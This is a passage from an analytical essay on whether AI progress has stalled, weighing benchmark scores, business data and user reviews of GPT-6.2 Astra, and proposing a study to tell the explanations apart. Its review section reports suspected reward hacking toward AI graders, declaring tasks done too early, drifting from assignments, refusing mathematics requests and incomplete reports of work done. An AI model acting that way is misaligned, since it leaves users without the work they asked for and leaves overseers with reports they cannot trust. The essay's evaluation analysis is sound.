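Lovely's essay also lost some support unrelated to benchmarks. In an update dated 12 November, TIME removed a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, saying MIT had since retracted it. The paper had claimed that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials when they used an AI tool.

The test scores in the essay do not rely on that paper, so the correction does not affect the argument that measured capability was rising. Lovely had cited the paper as evidence that AI was already speeding up science. The essay still says there is "some evidence" of this, but no longer gives any from the sciences. The retraction removed evidence that high scores lead to useful results, which many dissatisfied users doubt more than they doubt the scores themselves.

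### Gains that earn little

Gary Marcus told Newport that the 2025 models had better scores, but that he did not hear many companies calling them much more useful. Tangermann also quotes this remark in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6*. The remark is weak evidence, since satisfied companies have little reason to contact a well-known critic.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published a year later, is better evidence for the same conclusion. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents grew from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of firms reporting any effect on their profits before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

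That 37% counts firms regardless of the size of the effect, so it would be the same even if every firm in the group had doubled its profit from AI. But a year of much better models should have added some firms to the group, and apparently there was no net increase.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied AI's effect on software development, where the models have improved most. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so there was little sign that users wanted the extra software.

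Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain can shrink on the way. Suppose that writing code takes up a share f of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part s times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If we treat a 180% rise in activity as coding 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30% when f is 36%. The remaining 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting approval. If a later model doubled coding speed again, the rise in releases would go from 30% to only 42%, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is a generous estimate of AI's effect, because 180% is the top of the reported range and more activity can mean more code that nobody needs.

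Checking the AI's work may not get faster. In a survey by the American software company Harness, which the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun cites, developers said that AI produced code more quickly but also added a lot of less visible work. They spent 31% of their time reviewing code for accuracy or fixing bugs. An office worker in their twenties told the newspaper that summaries from leading AI models looked well organised but contained mistakes, and that checking them often took more time than they saved. The worker now uses AI at work only for limited purposes.

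A better model may not help someone who has to check its work. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. An AI drafts it in five minutes, the user needs 40 minutes to check it, and one draft in ten contains an error that takes 20 minutes to repair. She saves 13 minutes on average. If a new model halves the number of bad drafts, she saves 14. She will save much more only when she trusts the model enough to stop checking, and until then she is right that the new version has barely helped her. This is neither a task ceiling nor a judge ceiling, since she can see every error and would welcome fewer.

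Some programmers say better tools have helped them more than better models. In *its just a model*, the developer jmduke wrote that Claude Code had been the biggest step in software engineering in recent years, and that the models Astra and Fable had improved his life less than support for subagents and worktrees did. Subagents are helpers to which a coding agent hands parts of a job, and worktrees are separate copies of a project that let several agents work at once. He admitted that it was unfair to separate models from tools. Subagents are useful only if each can be left alone for a while, which wasn't possible until the models improved.

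The most obvious reply to Marcus is that customers are spending more on AI. This shows that AI is useful to its buyers, but not that the 2025 models were more useful than the 2024 ones. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, and companies would not keep paying for a product they found useless. But revenue can triple because three times as many people buy an unchanged product.

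The choice between a cheap model and an expensive one is better evidence, because it shows what the extra capability is worth to a buyer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many of the company's employees use Sol, the cheaper model, by default. The programmer Kevin Lacker turns to Astra only when Sol fails, and he found that the new Sol now accounted for more of his usage than Astra did. The stronger model added nothing for most of his work, but he still needed it for the rest, and Sol had improved too.

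A second reply is that useful results take time. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories got little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories around them. If companies are now at a similar stage, we should expect flat profits. McKinsey's finding that most large firms had not begun to scale up agents fits this account.

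The delay argument explains why profits might lag behind capability, but the profits have still not appeared, and its supporters can repeat it every year. If it is right, firms that reorganised early should at least be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not. Until someone finds that pattern, a manager who says two years of new models have not changed her results is describing them accurately.

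### GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and reviews

So far the models have improved, even if the benefits were small. A new model can also score higher on tests but be worse at what people ask of it. Many users made that complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026.

OpenAI reported that the model beat its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It led by 9 points on a test of scientific work. On a set of legal assignments, it passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

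The comparisons with Fable need some care. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had run Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, which makes the difference in cost look larger. Fable's score also left out nine of the 122 tasks. The two models were closer in outside tests. They were level on Epoch's index, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, put Fable ahead at its maximum setting and level at the next one down. Even so, Astra's scores were not poor.

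The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the model and published them ten days after its launch. He described the feedback as mostly negative and wrote that the model had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted it to do.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) described similar complaints from early testers, who said the model got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too early and gave confusing answers. The media company Every, whose 30-person team tests new models on its own work, said "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2." Its testers called the model a real step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon when they asked for a complete program.

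Every's verdict is useful because the same company had reviewed the previous version. In September, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* said that GPT-6 Astra had produced writing, consulting work and designs the team wanted to keep, though it added text and interface elements that nobody had asked for. Rising standards could explain some loss of enthusiasm in two months, but not why the team thought the writing had got worse. Every's testers knew which model they were using, though, so a blind comparison of the two versions would be stronger evidence.

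Other people were delighted. One user said that Astra proved hard results that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could not. Another said that Astra "carried" a mathematics project "over the finish line" after two months of work with Opus 5.5. A third called it an excellent reviewer of code written by other models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, published on the Chinese technology site ifanr, mochongyu (2026) tested the model and found the many bad reviews a little unfair, but observed that the smartest model is not necessarily the best one to use.

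Both groups could be right. Suppose a model succeeds only if it understands what the user wants and can then do it. In this invented example, an older model understands 95% of requests and a newer one 80%, while the share of hard tasks each can do once it has understood them rises from 60% to 90%. Both can do nearly every easy task, and the benchmark's instructions leave nothing to misunderstand:

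| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark problem | 60% | 90% |
| User's hard request | 57% | 72% |
| User's everyday request | 94% | 80% |

The benchmark accurately shows a large improvement, but the mathematician is also right to report about half of it, and the person with everyday requests is right to report more than three times as many failures.

Zvi suggested that the cause was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not mean to reward. Astra seemed to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. If OpenAI trained Astra against such graders, the same process could have raised its scores and made its behaviour worse. OpenAI has not said this happened, so it remains his guess.

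A model can improve on an alignment test and still have the problem a user means by "misaligned". The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on a test of professional tasks, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Zvi called the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it drifted away from its assignment, which a model can do even when it asks permission and protects personal data.

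Complaints about misread intent predate this release. In March, users disagreed about whether GPT-5.4 was good at working out what they meant. In February, The Focus AI, a company that compares models, asked 131 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Only 31 gave the right answer, which is to drive, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. The list may have included many small models, but anyone can see the mistake, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

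OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. When he announced the models, Altman said the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in the next releases. OpenAI also believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge. This is supported by the account of one user, who found Astra "basically unusable" for mathematics because it refused his requests, until an update made it good. Late fixes may explain some of the harshest early reviews, though Zvi still found most of the feedback negative ten days later.

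The company had also held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions or telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Since the company had recognized these problems itself, users who reported similar ones in the successor were unlikely to be misunderstanding an advanced model.

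Astra's release therefore combined a visible loss with gains that only some people saw. Mathematicians noticed the better proofs. Lower prices were among the least visible gains, because subscribers on a fixed monthly plan notice a cheaper model only if they had been hitting their usage limits. Other gains reached users indirectly. One person in Zvi's collection refused to deal with OpenAI's coding agent himself and had Claude call it as a subagent, which he said worked fine. He benefited from Astra's intelligence without talking to it, and he would have been right to call it unpleasant.

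The evidence about how many people felt each way is thin. Zvi's followers chose whether to reply, and Every is one company whose staff write for a living. Its verdict on Astra's prose is strong evidence about writing but not about physics. But we don't need a representative sample to reject the explanation that these users couldn't see the improvement. They set ordinary tasks, understood the answers and explained what was wrong with them.

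### An explanation that fits every reaction

Defenders of a new model can quote good reviews as evidence that it has improved, and they can always dismiss bad ones by saying that the critics gave it the wrong tasks or could not judge the answers. Since they can claim improvement either way, the reviews are not evidence for that claim.

If users are equally likely to complain whether or not a release is better, they are also equally likely to be content, so praise is no better evidence than complaints. Anyone who quotes the mathematicians in praise of Astra needs a reason to count their opinions and ignore Every's. We have good reason to trust the mathematicians because they can check a proof. Professional writers can likewise judge a paragraph, which is a reason to trust Every's verdict on the writing.

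A claim of unseen progress is testable when it rules something out. Someone who says that a model has improved on tasks most people never give it has to name those tasks, and drop the claim if people who do them for a living find no improvement. Someone who says that most people cannot recognise the better answers has to name the people who can, and drop the claim if they can't either. In both cases, the gain also has to appear on questions the new model has not seen before, with the old and new models running on comparable software. Anyone who blames disappointing profits on slow adoption has to say when the profits should arrive, because otherwise the explanation can never be proved wrong.

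Lovely's essay meets much of this standard because it names its tests and gives the scores, so OpenAI's audit could count as evidence against it. Altman's remark that chat was saturated meets far less of it, because he gave no measurement. Tangermann reported that Altman also told reporters people wanted ChatGPT to remember them and to have features that required it to understand them. If so, ordinary chat still had plenty of room for visible improvement, and users had asked for it.

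Sceptics can also make their position untestable. If they treat every high score as a sign of memorised answers and every useful result as a special case, no model could ever count as progress. A sceptic should be able to say in advance which result would change their mind.

A developer that needs investors has a strong incentive to describe a disappointing release as one that customers don't yet appreciate. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg. Customers also cannot check some developers' claims. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that AI would give better medical and legal advice than human doctors and lawyers, which a patient would struggle to dispute.

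That interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence, but it does not make the claims false. OpenAI's audit cast doubt on a benchmark that had supported its own announcements, and Altman admitted on launch day that the new models were not as pleasant to use as they should be. Some of a company's statements are also easier for others to test. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses "top human intelligence in some domains", but did not name the domains in that post. OpenAI's suggestion that some reviewers missed the final improvements is much easier to test, because those reviewers can repeat their tasks on the finished model and see whether it still gets stuck in loops or stops too soon.

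## How to tell an unseen improvement from a real stall

Each explanation for a perceived plateau predicts a different pattern when people compare an old model with a new one:

| Explanation | What stays flat | What rises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stall | Everything, including scores on hard self-checking tasks | Nothing | The new model solves more hard tasks that neither model has seen |
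| Task ceiling | Win rate on easy prompts, with few rejections | Win rate or scores on hard prompts | People often reject both answers to easy prompts |
| Judge ceiling | Win rate among lay raters on hard prompts | Win rate among experts, or automatic checks, on the same prompts | Experts also split evenly |
| Rising standards | Share of answers people find good enough | New model's win rate over the old one | Verdicts on unchanged answers get no harsher |
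| Lack of access | Impressions of people still using the old model | The same people's impressions once they have the new one | They notice nothing after switching |

The win rates are for the new model, so "flat" means close to 50%. One measurement is rarely enough to tell which row applies. If lay raters split evenly on hard legal questions, for example, the models may have stopped improving at law, or the raters may be unable to see the improvement (a judge ceiling).

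The table applies to one kind of work at a time. Models could improve at algebra while stalling at fiction, so better algebra scores would not be evidence against a novelist's complaint. Two explanations can also be true at once. For example, clients may be unable to judge legal advice and still expect more of it every year.

### A study that would separate the explanations

A researcher would start with two models from the same company, released perhaps a year apart, and run both with the same software and settings, because settings alone can change the scores. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the official setup and 38.3% once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. If a researcher turned those settings on only for the newer model, the settings might account for most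 of the apparent progress.

The next step is to sort the prompts by difficulty before anyone sees the new model's answers. Specialists could estimate how long each prompt would take them, or the researcher could count how many older models fail it. Someone who sorted the prompts afterwards could call every tied prompt "easy", and the task-ceiling explanation would then fit any result. Some of the hard prompts should have answers that can be checked automatically, such as programming tasks with hidden tests.

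Lay raters and experts then judge the same pairs of answers in random order, with the models' names hidden. They say which answer is better and whether each one is good enough. Arena's buttons don't collect the second judgment for each answer, because a vote for one answer doesn't show whether the other was good enough.

To measure changes in standards, raters also mark a set of saved answers at the start and again a year later, much as Chen and colleagues used unchanged models. In their data, votes cast in the same week tended to be correlated, and an analysis that ignored this would have made their main estimate look more than twice as precise as it was. The researcher should therefore collect votes over many weeks, not just around a launch. The most active 1% of voters also cast 22% of the votes, so limiting the votes per person would stop a few enthusiasts from dominating the results.

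To test for lack of access, the researcher randomly assigns each volunteer the old or the new model, under a neutral name, for a month. The volunteers use it for their own requests and then say whether it is better than what they had before. The comparison group is necessary because some people will report an improvement even with the old model.

No study can show that a win rate is exactly 50%, so the researcher has to decide in advance how close to 50% counts as no improvement. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a true rate of 55% could still produce a result of 50%. Cutting the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons.

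### Invented results, read through the table

Suppose the study made 400 comparisons for each kind of prompt and each group of raters. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of prompt | New model's win rate, lay raters | New model's win rate, experts | Experts rejected both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday emails | 51% | 52% | 3% |
| Hard legal questions | 52% | 71% | 24% |
| Hard programming jobs | 54% | 73% | 20% |
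| Short stories | 49% | 51% | 45% |

On the programming jobs, the old model's code passed the hidden tests 38% of the time and the new model's 64%.

The email results fit a task ceiling: neither group had a clear preference, experts almost never rejected both drafts, and the new model won on harder work. The results for the legal questions fit a judge ceiling, since lawyers saw a difference that lay raters missed. The programming jobs show the same pattern, and the hidden test results match the experts' judgments, so programmers' liking for a certain style can't explain it. For the legal questions, the researcher could rule out a shared taste by asking the lawyers to mark specific errors.

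The short stories look like a real stall. Experts rejected both stories nearly half the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement, yet they preferred the new model's story only 51% of the time. Half of the experts may still have liked the new style while the other half disliked it. Retesting the same people would show whether that happened.

A leaderboard that used equal numbers of these lay votes would put the new model about 10 Elo points ahead. Readers would probably conclude that very little had changed, but that is true only of the emails and stories.

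Suppose lawyers accepted 60% of the old model's answers last year and accept 60% of the new model's answers this year. When they mark last year's saved answers again, they accept only 48%. By this year's standard the new model is 12 points better, but the acceptance rate stayed at 60% because the lawyers' standards rose.

Finally, suppose 60% of the lawyers who used the new model for a month noticed an improvement, compared with 25% of those who unknowingly got the old one. Suppose also that the figures for office workers who mostly write emails were 27% and 25%. Lack of access would then help explain why the lawyers had thought AI had stopped improving, but giving the office workers the new model would not change their minds.

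### Keeping a list of failed tasks

One person can run a much smaller version of this study. Willison advises saving the tasks that models fail and retrying them on later models, a tip he got from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. When a saved task starts to work, the improvement is obvious. Willison's example from November 2025 was Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which could draw usable infographics, something earlier models had been "laughably incapable" of doing.

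A list like this needs far fewer trials than a blind comparison of everyday answers, because every task on it has room for improvement. Suppose a new model solves six tasks on the list that the old one fails, and the old one solves none that the new one fails. If the models were equally good, the chance that all six differences would favor the same model would be only about 3%.

The old model has to retry the tasks too, because its answers vary between attempts. If someone saves twenty tasks after a single failure each, and the model can do each of them half the time, it will solve about ten on the next attempt without any improvement. If a task is saved only after four failures in a row, only about one in sixteen such tasks will be included.

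For each task, it helps to save the exact prompt, any files, the model and its settings, and a sentence stating what a correct answer must contain. Writing that sentence in advance makes it harder to raise the standard later without noticing. The tasks should also stay private, since a published task can end up in a future model's training data.

The method's main weakness is that people can only save failures they recognise. The tenant who trusted a repealed statute would never put that answer on her list unless a lawyer had caught the mistake. A list of failures also can't show that a model has got worse. Someone who judged GPT-6.2 Astra only on tasks its predecessor had failed could miss the decline in writing that Every's testers reported. A second list, of things the current model does reliably, would reveal such a decline.

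### What FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 rule out

Checkable results on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, contradict the idea that AI stopped improving everywhere after mid-2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the later score as 98%.

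Those scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and no model could get credit on the faulty problems, the July 2025 score on the sound ones would have been about 9%. The corrections can therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

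The other test is ARC-AGI-3. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, introduced it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, in which a model must explore and work out the goal for itself. The score depends partly on how few moves the model needs compared with people. These scores are on the standard harness, or probably so for the two from July, since ARC Prize began reporting a second harness only in September:

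| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |

Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the first figure was the best at the benchmark's launch. The July scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

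The public probably didn't notice this improvement because most people never ask a chatbot to play an unfamiliar game. A judge ceiling doesn't explain it, since people can solve all of these games, and ARC Prize chose its roughly 500 human testers without regard to puzzle experience.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. With a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The standard harness is better for detecting a stall because it gives every model the same minimal software. The second harness may be closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses similar features in ChatGPT and Codex.

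Neither test is very informative about open-ended work. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to mark them right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. It still grew, so this was not a stall, and staff may also have given better models messier work, which would lower the figure. Rerunning June's tasks on October's models would show the size of any such effect. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a similar warning about its own study of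 Anthropic, saying that its index covered easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

METR has begun to test models on work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that current models are weak at such work, but not whether they are improving. An old model and a new one both score zero if all their designs are useless, even if the new model's designs are closer to being useful. The researchers could learn more by comparing the two models' designs without knowing which model produced each one.

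### The rows that still need a direct test

The evidence for the other rows is less complete. Arena's categories cannot confirm a task ceiling, because each one rests on different votes.

Studies of crowd workers in 2023, professional translators and expert readers of fiction support the judge ceiling. None of them had lay and expert raters judge the same answers from successive releases of a recent chatbot, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown. The evidence for rising standards is the strongest direct evidence, but it ends in August 2024.

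Lack of access to better models is the easiest explanation to test, but no one has yet run a proper experiment. OpenAI could give a random group of free users the paid model without telling them, then ask whether ChatGPT had improved.

### When the measuring tool reaches its limit

Benchmarks can also make progress look stalled. Between June and November 2026, ten releases on ARC Prize's list scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles. Someone who followed only that test would have seen no progress at the top for five months. Yet one of the ten, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3 while another, GPT-6.2, scored 100%, although they may have used different harnesses. FrontierMath Tier 4 can also no longer show whether progress has stalled, because even a model much better than GPT-6 Astra could gain at most 2.4 points on it.

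A test that is too hard can be just as misleading. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the older Opus 4.6. Under the Rasch formula, a model that starts at 0.5% and improves in one-unit steps would score 1.3%, 3.6%, 9%, 22%, 43% and then 67%. The first three steps add less than 9 points, and the next three add 58. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't follow that formula exactly, but the sudden rise in its scores in the summer of 2026 may likewise have come from steadier improvement that did not show in the scores at first.

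In May 2026, METR called its measure of task length unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it was then using. Reportedly, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person that long, which is too few to distinguish models well. A model that succeeds half the time has a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, while one that succeeds 80% of the time has a 26% chance of solving three or fewer. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

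Equal multiples on METR's scale do not represent equal improvements either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a person needs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI improved steadily, its time horizon would rise quickly to about 30 minutes and then appear to slow down. METR's figures kept rising quickly past 30 minutes, which suggests that the later gains were larger than the multiples alone imply.

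Language models that grade other models' answers have a similar limit. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, noticed it while choosing a model to write summaries at the software company ServiceNow. They had an AI judge score eight models' summaries of 445 contracts, including summaries by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale where 1 means no invented content, the models' averages were within 0.00225 of one another. The judge still separated them on completeness, where the range was 0.182. On three public document collections, scored out of 10, every model averaged at least 9.97 for avoiding invented content.

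Fahimi and colleagues warn that such close scores don't mean the summaries are equally good. They propose a more detailed method, in which a language model first lists a document's main facts and supporting details. One of their scores is

(share of main facts kept) × (1 − share of supporting details kept).

A summary that keeps two of four main facts and leaves out two of three supporting details scores 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.33. On the contracts, the highest and lowest of the eight models differed by 0.32 to 0.48 on this score and two related ones.

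A wider spread of scores makes it easier to rank the models, but the ranking may be wrong. This formula gives zero to a summary that keeps every main fact and every detail, even if the reader wanted the details. Fahimi and colleagues have not yet checked their scores against human preferences. They mention direct comparison of two answers as the standard way to avoid reaching the end of the scale. That helps only if the rater can see a difference between the answers.
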